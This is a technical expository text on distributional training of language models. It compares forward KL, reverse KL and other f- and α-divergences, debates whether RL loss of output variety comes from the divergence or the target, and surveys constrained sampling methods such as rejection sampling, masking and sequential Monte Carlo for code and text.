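All the divergences used in distributional training are zero when the model equals the target and positive otherwise, so they share one optimum. The choice between them matters because training rarely reaches that optimum. In most experiments, models trained with reverse KL satisfy the constraint more often but produce less varied outputs than models trained with divergences closer to forward KL. Researchers disagree about whether reverse KL causes the loss of variety seen in reinforcement learning or whether the targets were already too narrow.

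### One optimum, several models

If training could produce only the two imperfect models from the four-program example, minimizing reverse KL would select the model that writes only A, while minimizing forward KL would select the one that balances A and B correctly but writes a program that fails to compile one time in ten.

Go and colleagues give two reasons why the choice of divergence matters in real training. The network may be unable to represent the target, in which case the closest model it can represent depends on the divergence used to measure closeness. Even if the network can represent the target, each divergence produces a different loss landscape, so training runs of the same length end with different models.

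GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate the first reason by fitting a distribution with two peaks. When the fitted model is a single bell curve, it covers one peak under reverse KL and stretches across both under forward KL. When every point has its own adjustable probability, either divergence recovers both peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues count large language models among the models flexible enough to do this. That is plausible for simple constraints, but less so when the right next token depends on whether a difficult proof will succeed.

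### A policy gradient for any f-divergence

Go and colleagues extended distributional policy gradients to a large family of divergences. An f-divergence starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(x) f( π(x)/p(x) )

A text with zero probability under the target contributes π(x) times f′(∞), the limit of f's slope as its argument grows. The function f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, and f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL.

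Their theorem states that

∇D_f(π‖p) = Σ π(x) f′( π(x)/p(x) ) ∇log π(x)

For texts with nonzero probability under the target p, differentiating p f(π/p) gives f′(π/p)∇π, which equals π f′(π/p)∇log π. Summing this over texts gives an average over the model's own samples, so an ordinary policy gradient with pseudo-reward −f′(π/p) can reduce any f-divergence. This method is called f-DPG. The original distributional policy gradient is the forward KL case, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the case of reverse KL to the reward-tilted target.

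The table compares four pseudo-rewards as functions of u = p(x)/π(x), which is above 1 for texts the model produces too rarely. Subtracting a constant baseline sets each one to zero at u = 1 without changing the expected gradient.

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | u = 0 | u = 0.01 | u = 2 | u = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u − 1 | −1 | −0.99 | +1 | +999 |
| Reverse KL | log u | −∞ | −4.6 | +0.69 | +6.9 |
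| Total variation | +0.5 if u > 1, −0.5 if u < 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + u)/2) | −0.69 | −0.68 | +0.41 | +6.2 |

In the first two rows, the pseudo-reward for forward KL is a ratio, which has no upper limit, and the one for reverse KL is the logarithm of that ratio, which has no lower limit. Total variation's pseudo-reward is limited in both directions, but it stays at one half in size however close the model gets to the target, which makes the last stage of training noisy. Jensen–Shannon limits the penalty, and its positive reward grows only logarithmically.

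### Forward KL beaten on its own measure

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The first task was to write text with positive sentiment. The reward was log φ(x), where φ(x) is the probability a classifier gives that the text is positive. With β set to 0.1, the target was proportional to a(x)φ(x)¹⁰, so a text rated 0.9 keeps about 35% of its weight and one rated 0.5 keeps 0.1%.

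Reverse KL matched its reputation here. Training on it gave the highest reward and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences, and its output had low entropy. Training on any of the other three reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

The second task required one of four words, whose frequencies in GPT-2's texts ranged from 1 in 1,000 ("amazing") to 8 in a million ("Wikileaks"). Reverse KL is infinite with the filter target, so the experiments used it only with a reward-tilted version. The model trained to minimize forward KL did worse than every other variant on all the measures, including forward KL.

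Go and colleagues attribute this to noise. When the samples come from the base model, a text containing "Wikileaks" has a weight of 125,000, and almost no batch contains such a text. A noisy gradient toward the right objective can leave a model further from the optimum than a steadier gradient toward a different objective with the same optimum.

Another possible explanation is that importance sampling understated the forward KL of models that miss part of the target, which would make the other methods look better than they are. But it would then also underestimate Z, and when Go and colleagues checked their estimates of Z, the estimates converged to the true value.

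They also tested a target that the trained model could represent, namely another pretrained model with the same architecture. Forward KL still lagged and its pseudo-rewards were still noisy, so limited capacity does not explain its poor performance. Reverse KL lost entropy early in training, then recovered and covered the rest of the target. This suggests that if a model can represent the target and training continues long enough, reverse KL reduces the variety of its outputs only temporarily.

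The divergences ranked similarly on two further tasks. In the first, all the biographies had to be about scientists and half about women. Reverse KL came closest to the target but lost some entropy, and forward KL came last. In the second, summarisation with the named-entity constraint, Jensen–Shannon converged better than forward KL.

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The reward rose smoothly with size for every divergence, and the ranking of the divergences stayed broadly the same. They expect this to continue in larger models, though 1.5 billion parameters is small by current standards and sentiment is an easy constraint. Across their tasks, reverse KL gave high compliance and low variety, while forward KL did the opposite. Jensen–Shannon was a good compromise, and they recommend it as a default.

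### Adjusting the divergence continuously

Kruszewski and colleagues replaced the choice among separate divergences with a dial. The α-divergences run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1, and their pseudo-reward is

( (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1 − α)

At α = 0 this is p/π − 1, and as α approaches 1 it approaches log(p/π). They call the method α-DPG. For training they drop the constant 1/(1 − α) and cap the result:

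min( (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

They then subtract the average pseudo-reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The cap takes effect when p/π exceeds 11 at α = 0, or about 24 at α = 0.25. The cap does not move the optimum, where p/π is always 1.

At α = 0.999, a correct text gets a reward of 0 if the model produces it at the right frequency and only 0.007 if the model produces it a thousand times too rarely, while an incorrect text gets −1. The ratio of target to model probability therefore hardly affects the reward, and the update is close to plain REINFORCE with a reward for correct texts.

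They also prove an identity that shows exactly what the dial does. It extends the earlier split of the forward KL to every α between 0 and 1, with s again the share of the model's texts that pass the checker and π_pass the distribution of those texts:

D_α(π, p) = (1 − s^α) / (α(1 − α)) + s^α D_α(π_pass, p)

The first term penalizes failing, and the second penalizes producing the wrong mix of passing texts. For a model that fails one time in ten, the first term is 0.11 at α = 0, about 1 at α = 0.9 and about 100 at α = 0.999. For a language model, the divergence in the second term stays finite as α approaches 1. So near α = 1, a model with a slightly higher pass rate scores better than one with a much better mix of passing texts.

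In their toy example, the target splits evenly between two texts. A model that gives each text 33% and puts the rest outside the target has a forward KL of 0.42 nats, against 0.57 for a model that gives them 80% and 10%. By α = 0.5 the order has reversed, and the first model has the higher divergence, 0.75 against 0.58.

### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. It suits this purpose because a theorem can have many valid proofs, and for a hard theorem, finding one is enough. Kruszewski and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters trained to write Lean proofs. They used about 10,000 problems from a public collection, all known to be solvable, and held back 200 for testing. They used the filter target, with b(x) = 1 if Lean accepts the proof.

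Each of the 200 training steps used four attempts at each of 128 problems. The same four attempts were also used to estimate Z for that problem, with a floor of 0.0001. A more careful estimate from 128 samples of the base model gave no clear advantage.

The evaluation drew 256 attempts at each test problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which measures precision, and pass@256 is the share of problems solved at least once, which measures coverage. Plain GRPO, GPG and ReMax ran without a KL penalty, while the runs with a bonus for unlikely proofs or a reward for success within a group used a very small one (β = 0.001).

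| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GPG, a simpler policy gradient | 71.8% | 81.0% |
| ReMax, with a different baseline | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| Reward for success within a group of attempts | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
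| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO is much better than the base model when only one attempt is allowed. By 16 attempts the base model has overtaken it. The reason is that GRPO improves many problems and gives up on others. It turned many problems of medium or high difficulty into easy ones, which the model solves at least 80% of the time, but the number of problems solved at least once fell from 173 to 162. At least 11 problems that the base model could solve had therefore become unsolvable within the same budget. With α = 0.25, only three did, and the total rose to 177. (An occasional loss means little, because a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will still fail all 256 about 8% of the time.)

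Variety in the proofs followed the same pattern. Kruszewski and colleagues counted how often each model used each lemma and computed the entropy of those counts. The base model's variety was equivalent to choosing evenly among about 63 lemmas. Training with α = 0.25 reduced this to about 48, and GRPO reduced it to 13. On one problem they examined more closely, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

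Adjusting α works, then, but its advantage over the alternatives is modest. Each test problem counts for half a percentage point, so α = 0.25 solves 15 more problems than GRPO, four more than the base model and three more than GRPO with a strong KL penalty. That penalty takes one line of code in any reinforcement learning library. Results between the extremes are also uneven. α = 0.96 appears excellent, at 69.6% and 86.0%, but α = 0.97 solves nine fewer problems.

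Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from one task and one base model. They also report that, without the cap, training becomes unstable when α is about 0.5 or lower. Khalifa and colleagues had controlled the same noise with a separate proposal that they replaced only when the model improved, but this method requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

None of these models is close to the target. The filter target succeeds on every attempt at any problem the base model can ever solve, so its pass@1 on the test set would be at least 86.5%, while the best trained model reached 72.2%. The comparison shows which way each divergence moves a model in 200 steps and how that carries over to new problems, but not where training with each would eventually converge.

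### Is the divergence to blame, or the target?

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the target is sound and that variety is lost because a mode-seeking divergence is used to approximate it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also identifies reverse KL as a primary cause. It replaces GRPO's usual KL penalty with a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. For models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, it reports better pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO in mathematics and writing database queries.

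GX-Chen and colleagues disagree that the choice of divergence decides how much variety survives. They find that under common settings, even a perfect optimiser would produce outputs that lack variety. This happens when β is very small and rewards are graded. It also happens when all correct answers get the same reward, because the target then keeps the base model's relative probabilities for them at every β. A correct proof that the base model rarely writes stays rare relative to other correct proofs, and neither better exploration nor a different divergence would change that.

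Part of this dispute is about what counts as variety. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the variety the base model had. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. In the four-program example, a model that writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time is perfect by the first standard, but a more even split would be better by the second.

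To produce an even split, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards. Their method, MARA, picks the correct answer z with the highest base probability in each batch, and gives every correct answer y the reward

r(z) + β( log a(z) − log a(y) )

Rarer answers receive a slightly higher reward, just enough to offset their lower probability under the base model. With β = 0.1, program A still receives a reward of 1 and program B receives 1.14, so the reward-tilted target gives them equal probability.

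In one test, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer with either 1 or 2, both equally rewarded. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers about equally often. On open-ended questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA and a forward KL penalty gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the base model. But on a measure of diversity based on meaning, MARA scored the same as GRPO, and both scored below the base model.

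MARA's success is the best evidence for this side of the dispute, because MARA also worked with the usual penalty, under which training minimises a reverse KL. A mode-seeking divergence can evidently find two modes if the target gives them equal probability. However, equal probability is a strange goal for long texts. Most valid proofs within a length limit are padded or roundabout ones that the base model would almost never write, and a model trained all the way to the optimum would produce one of these nearly every time.

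The same experiment also shows that the target cannot fully explain the collapse. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, the answer the base model preferred, but a few ended on 2, even though no reward-tilted target ranks 2 above 1 when the rewards are equal. At small β, the penalty for the wrong mix is tiny, as the calculation for β = 0.001 showed, so chance in the early samples can decide the outcome.

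The α-DPG results support the same conclusion. The runs at α = 0.25 and α = 0.999 had the same target, data and number of steps but differed by 14 problems in coverage, so a broad target does not guarantee a broad model. However, the GRPO run in that comparison had no KL penalty, so it had no unique target that reverse KL could have caused it to miss. When Kruszewski and colleagues added a strong penalty, still with reverse KL, the model kept its coverage and gained less precision.

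The improvement reported in *The Choice of Divergence* does not settle the question either. GX-Chen and colleagues proved that changing the direction of the penalty changes the target as well as the training signal, so either could explain the improvement. They are more careful on this point in the revised version of their paper, for ICLR 2026, than in the first, and now write that the regulariser determines both the shape of the target and the divergence being minimised.

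*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to maximising average reward rather than to either of these. This explanation is similar to the complaint about reverse KL, because the identity above shows that the objective near α = 1 is almost entirely the pass rate, which is the average reward. In both explanations, the objective puts very little weight on the mix of correct answers.

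On this evidence, the target limits how much variety a perfectly trained model would have, and the divergence strongly affects how much is left when training stops early. Reverse KL does not necessarily destroy variety, given MARA and the recovery that Go and colleagues observed. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to test whether a model that starts with broad coverage keeps it. If it did, the path of training would matter more than the final divergence.

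More variety is not always better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reverse KL also protects old skills better, because it can shift one kind of output toward a new goal without disturbing the rest, while forward KL pulls probability toward whatever the new data contains. That argument concerns supervised training on new data. A filter target, by contrast, already contains the base model's own correct answers, so covering the target preserves them.

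### FlowRL and its critics

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, kept reverse KL but made the target explicit. It is proportional to a(x)exp(15 r(x)), where r(x) is the reward after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation within each group of eight answers. When the reward has only two values, a correct answer's exponential factor is more than a trillion times that of an incorrect one, so the target is practically the filter target.

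The training loss comes from generative flow networks, a family of methods for sampling objects in proportion to a reward:

( log Z + log π(x) − 15 r(x) − log a(x) )²

If this is zero for every text, π equals the target. A small neural network predicts log Z from the prompt, which removes the need to estimate it by sampling. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss has the same gradient in expectation as reverse KL. They chose the reverse direction because they could sample from the model but not from the target. Distributional policy gradients get around this limitation by using importance weights.

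On long answers the loss was unstable, so they divided both log-probabilities by the length of the answer. This step, which they describe as reward shaping, also changes the target, so the relative probabilities of correct answers are no longer those of the base model. When the new loss is zero, log(π/a) is proportional to length for answers with equal rewards. If training makes a short correct answer 10 times as likely as it was under the base model, an equally correct answer of twice the length should become 100 times as likely.

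FlowRL still did well in its own tests. With Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, on six mathematics benchmarks. Its solutions were also more diverse. The gain is notable because these figures measure precision, as average accuracy over 16 answers, and methods that preserve variety usually lose precision.

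Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL remains prone to collapse because it still minimises reverse KL. They add a second loss to GRPO that penalises the squared difference between two distributions over each group of sampled answers, one computed from the rewards and the other from the model's length-adjusted probabilities. They present this as an approximation to forward KL that avoids its exploding weights.

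They tested it mainly on optimisation problems that have many valid solutions but few good ones, such as finding a short tour through many cities. The main measure compares the quality of each solution with that of a conventional solver's solution, and gives invalid solutions a score of zero.

| Method | Optimisation problems with images | Six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.4% | 42.5% |
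| FlowRL | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| *Beyond Mode Collapse* | 43.1% | 44.5% |

In these tests FlowRL did worse than GRPO at mathematics, the opposite of what the FlowRL paper reported. The two teams used different versions of Qwen2.5 and different training problems, so neither result refutes the other, but FlowRL's advantage is evidently not robust.

The improvement by Li and colleagues is real, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. When they trained with the matching loss alone, the score was 38.5%, almost the same as with GRPO. Squared error is also symmetric between the two distributions. Forward KL makes the model cover the target because its penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for an output in the target approaches zero, and squared error has no such penalty. Like the group rewards for language shares, squared error also cannot restore an answer that the model has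 stopped producing.

Their measurements of variety are odder still, because the model trained with their method had lower entropy than the GRPO model. They interpret this as confident reasoning in place of confusion. That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method works by preserving variety. Their derivation has a similar problem. It shows that without an entropy bonus, the implicit target of GRPO shrinks to the single highest-reward answer. Minimizing forward KL to that target would also produce a single answer, so by their own argument the loss of variety comes from the target rather than the divergence.

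Diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right, provide a cleaner test of forward KL. In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained such models toward the reward-tilted target with importance weights, as a distributional policy gradient does. Forward KL failed with small training batches, which they remedied in part by subtracting a baseline from the weights. With these changes, accuracy on reasoning benchmarks was up to 40 percentage points higher than with earlier reinforcement learning methods. This is consistent with Go and colleagues' view that noise is forward KL's main practical weakness, and it shows that the noise can be managed at a useful scale.

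### Different wording or different ideas

Many measures of variety are based on words, tokens or entropy, so a model can score well on them by rephrasing the same solution. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) measured how many different approaches a model takes to a mathematics problem. Every model trained by reinforcement learning with a checker took fewer approaches than its base model. Algorithms designed to preserve diversity did not do significantly better than plain GRPO, and the number of approaches kept falling during training with every algorithm tested.

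That finding should lower confidence in any claim that variety is preserved if the claim rests on surface measures, including the entropy figures from the GPT-2 experiments. The concern applies less to the Lean results, because two proofs that use different lemmas usually differ in more than wording, and if only one model can prove a theorem, the models differ in what they can do.

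## Can the target be sampled without training?

Anyone who can run the base model and the checker can sample exactly from the filter target without training, by generating texts and keeping those that pass. This wastes the computation used on rejected texts, and the waste becomes enormous when few texts pass. Most alternatives waste less computation but introduce some error.

### Filtering finished texts

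Filtering, formally called rejection sampling, draws texts from the base model until one passes the checker. This takes 1/Z draws per output on average, or about 1.8 for the Python model and 167 for the translation model. At the translation model's pass rate of 0.6%, half of the outputs take more than 115 draws, and one in twenty takes about 500 or more. Sampling never ends for a prompt with no passing answer, such as one of the function signatures that seem to violate PEP 8 by themselves.

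If the target gives texts graded scores, the sampler must decide at random whether to keep each text. Suppose the texts are drawn from a model q, and a constant c is at least P(x)/q(x) for every text x. Keeping each draw with probability P(x)/(c q(x)) gives exact samples from p, and the share of draws kept is Z/c. In the earlier example of raising a feature from 10% to 50% of texts, the target multiplies the weight of texts with the feature by 9, so c is 9. The sampler keeps every text with the feature and one in nine of the others, or 20% of all draws.

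The draws could also come from a trained model that passes more often than the base model. But then nobody knows the largest value that P(x)/q(x) takes over all possible texts, and a single text that q badly neglects forces c to be huge. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, drop the requirement that c be an upper bound. Their method, quasi-rejection sampling, keeps each draw with probability

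min( 1, P(x) / (c q(x)) )

The output distribution is then proportional to min(P(x), c q(x)). Texts whose ratio P/q exceeds c are sampled too rarely, while all the others keep the right frequencies relative to one another. The total variation distance from the target is at most the total probability, under the target, of texts whose ratio exceeds c, so raising c improves accuracy but requires more draws.

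For example, the partly trained model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Its ratios P/q are 0.67 for A and 1 for B.

| c | Share of A kept | Share of B kept | Share of all draws kept | A and B in the output | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 86% and 14% | 0.057 |
| 0.8 | 83% | 100% | 60% | 83% and 17% | 0.033 |
| 1 | 67% | 100% | 50% | 80% and 20% | 0 |

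At c = 1 the output is exact, but the sampler keeps no more draws than filtering the base model would. For a filter target, an exact sampler keeps more only if its proposal gives every passing text a higher probability than the base model does, and this proposal produces B exactly as often as the base model does.

Accepting a small error can greatly reduce the sampling needed, though. Eikema and colleagues took the model that Khalifa and colleagues had trained to write biographies of scientists, half of them women. On its own, the model wrote about scientists 69.0% of the time and about women 27.3% of the time. Quasi-rejection sampling that kept one draw in ten raised these shares to 99.7% and 44.8%, with a total variation distance of 0.27 from the target. Keeping one draw in a thousand raised them to 99.8% and 49.5%. Ten draws per biography is a modest number for nearly meeting both constraints,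 given that the base model wrote about women scientists only 0.14% of the time.

They also tried several proposals for sampling texts that contain "Wikileaks". A model trained with a distributional policy gradient was a better proposal than any of five prompts that mentioned or hinted at the word. For a paraphrasing task, they drew samples from a translation system that turned English into German and back. They kept only one draw in 100,000, but the distance from the target was still 0.42 for one of the three test sentences.

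With this method, we can also measure the error, because the draws used for sampling can be used to estimate Z and the distance to the target. However, these estimates miss any part of the target that q almost never produces.

### Markov chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with some text and changes it repeatedly, with rules that make the sequence of texts settle into the target distribution. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, give the standard recipe, Metropolis–Hastings. From the current text x, propose a new text y with probability q(y|x), for example by replacing one word. Accept the change with probability

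min( 1, P(y) q(x|y) / ( P(x) q(y|x) ) )

and otherwise stay at x. Z cancels from the ratio, so the algorithm needs only the unnormalised scores. If the chain can get from any text to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period, its distribution converges to p from every starting point.

The guarantee holds only in the limit, and the number of steps needed to get close, the mixing time, is usually unknown. Small edits also work poorly for code. Under a filter target, a text that fails the checker has a score of zero, so every intermediate text must pass. Renaming a variable means changing its declaration and every use, and the program doesn't compile until all of them are changed. Two good programs may therefore have no path of single-token edits between them, in which case the chain never reaches one from the other.

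Several earlier samplers used gradients of the energy to choose better edits. Du and colleagues show that three of them do not converge to their intended targets, because they treat text as points in a continuous space and either lack the correction this requires or cannot feasibly apply it. Du and colleagues' corrected samplers produced text that was more fluent and better met the control objectives. These methods help little with a hard constraint on code, because a compiler provides no gradient.

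A chain can also propose a whole new text at each step, independently of the current one. If the proposals come from the base model and the target is the filter target, the acceptance probability is 1 for passing texts and 0 for failing ones. The chain is then rejection sampling, except that it repeats the last passing text until another passes.

With a trained proposal, the Markov chain corrects the mix of passing texts, but slowly. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* on texts containing "amazing", starting from a proposal whose passing texts were about 2 nats from the target. They compared distributions by where in the text the word appeared, which gives a lower bound on the true KL. Compared with rejecting failures alone, halving this measure took 1.36 times as much computation with quasi-rejection sampling and 10 times as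 much with the Markov chain. Cutting it to a tenth took almost 10 times and 50 times as much, respectively. Eikema and colleagues found that chains of local edits did even worse, producing much poorer text at the same efficiency.

### Masking forbidden tokens

Filtering catches a mistake only after the model has finished the text. If a program can tell which next tokens can still lead to a valid text, constrained decoding (also called masking) can set the probability of all other tokens to zero before each draw. Every text that reaches its end is then valid, so the model has to write only one text to get a valid one.

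Masking does not sample from the filter target. Suppose the base model opens with token X 90% of the time and with Y 10% of the time, and then writes valid code 10% of the time after X and 90% of the time after Y. Valid programs that begin with X have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and those that begin with Y have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the filter target splits them 50–50. Masking keeps the 90–10 split because both tokens can lead to valid code. It then forces the texts that begin with X into endings that the base model would rarely have chosen.

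*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let h be the probability that the base model, continuing from a given beginning, ends with a valid text. The next-token probability under the target is then

p(v | beginning) = a(v | beginning) × h(beginning + v) / h(beginning)

For X this is 0.9 × 0.1/0.18 = 0.5. Masking amounts to replacing h with 1 whenever h is above zero, so a token with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to text that satisfies the constraint gets the same weight as a token that nearly always does.

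Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this in practice in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They prompted Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings beginning with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the model's first digit was 0 about half the time, after which the grammar allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates that, for a model that gives all 17 strings equal probability, masking with the same grammar produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17.

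A rule that guarantees a word can distort the distribution even more. Kim and colleagues had the small model Gemma-2B write 30-token texts and forced the last token to be "amazing" if the word had not yet appeared. Every text then contained the word, but the KL from the filter target to this sampler was 6.06 nats, about the same as to the unmodified model, which used the word in one text out of 435. The KL was this high because the word comes earlier in most of the target's texts. The forced sampler produces those texts exactly as rarely as the base model does, and nearly all of its output has the word only as the last token.

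Park and colleagues reduce the distortion with an algorithm called ASAp, which records the probability of the tokens that the mask removes. It begins as ordinary masking, with h set to 1 for every permitted beginning. After each sample, it lowers its estimates of h along the sampled text by subtracting the removed probability. In the binary example, a single sample of 00000 lowers the estimate for an opening 0 to almost zero, and later samples nearly always begin with 1. The estimates never fall below the true h and converge to it as samples accumulate. On program synthesis tasks, the outputs became more probable under the base model than those from masking.

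ASAp can take very long to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that when mistakes are common, the number of failing prefixes to discover grows exponentially with length, and ASAp then performs much like rejection sampling.

### Masking by type

Masking for programming languages long covered only syntax, though syntax errors are a small share of all errors. Mündler and colleagues extended it to types in TypeScript. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks complete programs, and most beginnings of a valid program are not valid programs. They built a parser that tracks the declared variables and their types, and a search over the operations that could turn the current expression into one of the required type. In the earlier `parseInt(num` example, this search finds `.toString()`.

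They tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of two standard sets of programming problems.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in compile errors, syntax only | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Reduction in compile errors, types | 75.3% | 52.1% |
| Increase in median running time, types | 39.1% | 52.1% |

The figures are for writing programs from a description. Fewer compile errors led to only a small increase in the number of correct programs, with pass@1 rising by 3.5% in relative terms. When the task was to repair a program that did not compile, pass@1 rose by 37%.

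Compile errors remain because the guarantee covers only programs the model finishes writing. In one case, the mask stopped CodeLlama from using `.sort` on a number, so it generated `.toString` instead and then chained string operations until it reached the length limit. This is an extreme case of the X and Y problem, since the permitted token had almost no chance of leading to a useful program.

In their evaluation, Mündler and colleagues also kept any unconstrained program that compiled and generated a masked one only after a failure. They did this because their parser did not cover all of TypeScript, but it also limits the distortion. Programs that compile without masking are exact samples from the filter target, so a model with a high pass rate stays close to that target. In the example with tokens X and Y, where only 18% of first attempts succeed, the share of X would fall from 90% to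 about 83%.

### Resampling unfinished texts

Sequential Monte Carlo writes several texts in parallel and moves effort from the unpromising ones to the promising ones along the way. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, introduced it as a general way to steer language models, at about the cost of beam search, a standard method that also carries several partial texts forward. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied it to code. Their algorithm starts with N empty texts of weight 1, called particles, and repeats three steps:

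1. Extend each particle by a token, drawn from the masked model.
2. Multiply its weight by the share of next-token probability that the mask left in place. If a slower check gives the longer text a different score, multiply by the ratio of the new score to the old.
3. Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and give them all equal weight.

In practice, the third step takes place only when the weights have become very uneven.

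The second step corrects the distortion. Suppose that every invalid program in the example with X and Y goes wrong at the second token. Of 100 particles, about 90 begin with X and 10 with Y. At the second token, the mask leaves 10% of the probability after X and 90% after Y, so each group has a total weight of about 9. Resampling then produces about 50 of each, as the target requires.

The weighted particles converge to the target as their number N grows, but with ten particles they may be far from it. Resampling also copies particles, so the texts from one run often share their opening lines, and getting ten independent samples takes ten full runs. If mistakes become visible only at the end of the text, the weights can't guide sampling before then, and the method does no better than reweighting finished texts.

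The ideal weight for an unfinished text depends on h, its chance of eventually passing. A function that estimates h is called a twist, and the method that uses it is called twisted sequential Monte Carlo. With an exact twist, the sampler could correct each token's probability directly and would need only one particle. In practice, a designer either trains a network to predict h, and does so again for each kind of constraint, or uses a partial check as a substitute. As a partial check for Python, Loula and colleagues ran the program written so far on a test case after each complete line and discarded it if it crashed. For the database language SQL, they checked that every column named so far belonged to one of the tables in the query.

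| Method, with ten particles where it uses several | Python data science (Llama 3 70B) | Text to SQL (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.3% | 53.1% |
| Masking by grammar | not used | 55.9% |
| Masking, with corrected weights | not used | 59.7% |
| The same, plus the slower check on finished texts | 34.6% | 61.8% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with the slower check throughout | 40.7% | 62.0% |

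The percentages are accuracies, weighted by the particles' final weights. Python needed no grammar because the model's syntax was already reliable. In SQL, correcting the distortion caused by masking raised accuracy by almost four percentage points, more than masking itself had.

The rise from 21.3% to 40.7% in Python overstates the algorithm's benefit, because the base model could not run its code on a test case. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since both use the same check, and there resampling gained about six points in Python and almost nothing in SQL. However, sequential Monte Carlo, using a tenth as many particles, did at least as well on both tasks as the method in the row above it. Loula and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence from each method's output to the target on one typical problem per task. The methods that corrected the weights were closer to the target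 than the one that did not. One problem per task is weak evidence, but it agrees with the accuracy results.

### Training a proposal and then filtering

Training alone cannot guarantee a constraint, because a fine-tuned model always gives some probability to texts that violate it. Kim and colleagues also prove that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, then for some base models and fast checkers, no fast token-by-token model can match the filter target, however it is trained or masked.

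The proof uses texts that state a logic puzzle and then propose a solution. Checking a proposed solution is quick, so b is fast to compute. Under the filter target, the statement of a puzzle has positive probability only if the puzzle has a solution. A token-by-token model with the same distribution could compute that probability in one pass over the statement, which would show whether a solution exists and so solve an NP-complete problem quickly.

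The proposed remedy, GUARD, combines two methods described above. It trains a model π toward the filter target with a distributional policy gradient, then samples from π and rejects texts that fail the filter. Every output therefore passes, and outputs follow the distribution of π's passing texts. The forward KL of π, as in the "amazing" experiment with *disco*, equals the forward KL of this distribution plus −log s, where s is the share of π's texts that pass. The average number of draws per output is 1/s. Neither term can be negative, so reducing π's forward KL lowers the upper limit on both the final error and the average number of draws.

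The first test required the word "amazing" in a 30-token text from Gemma-2B. Training raised the pass rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, which cut the average number of draws needed for a passing text from 435 to 2.4. The output was 0.63 nats from the target. Filtering cannot remove this gap, because it comes from the relative frequencies of the passing texts, but quasi-rejection sampling could reduce it with more computation.

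The second test used GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories. Each story had a gloomy opening and had to end with a sentence that a classifier rated as very positive. The pass rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%. There were only five openings, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the trained model would handle new ones.

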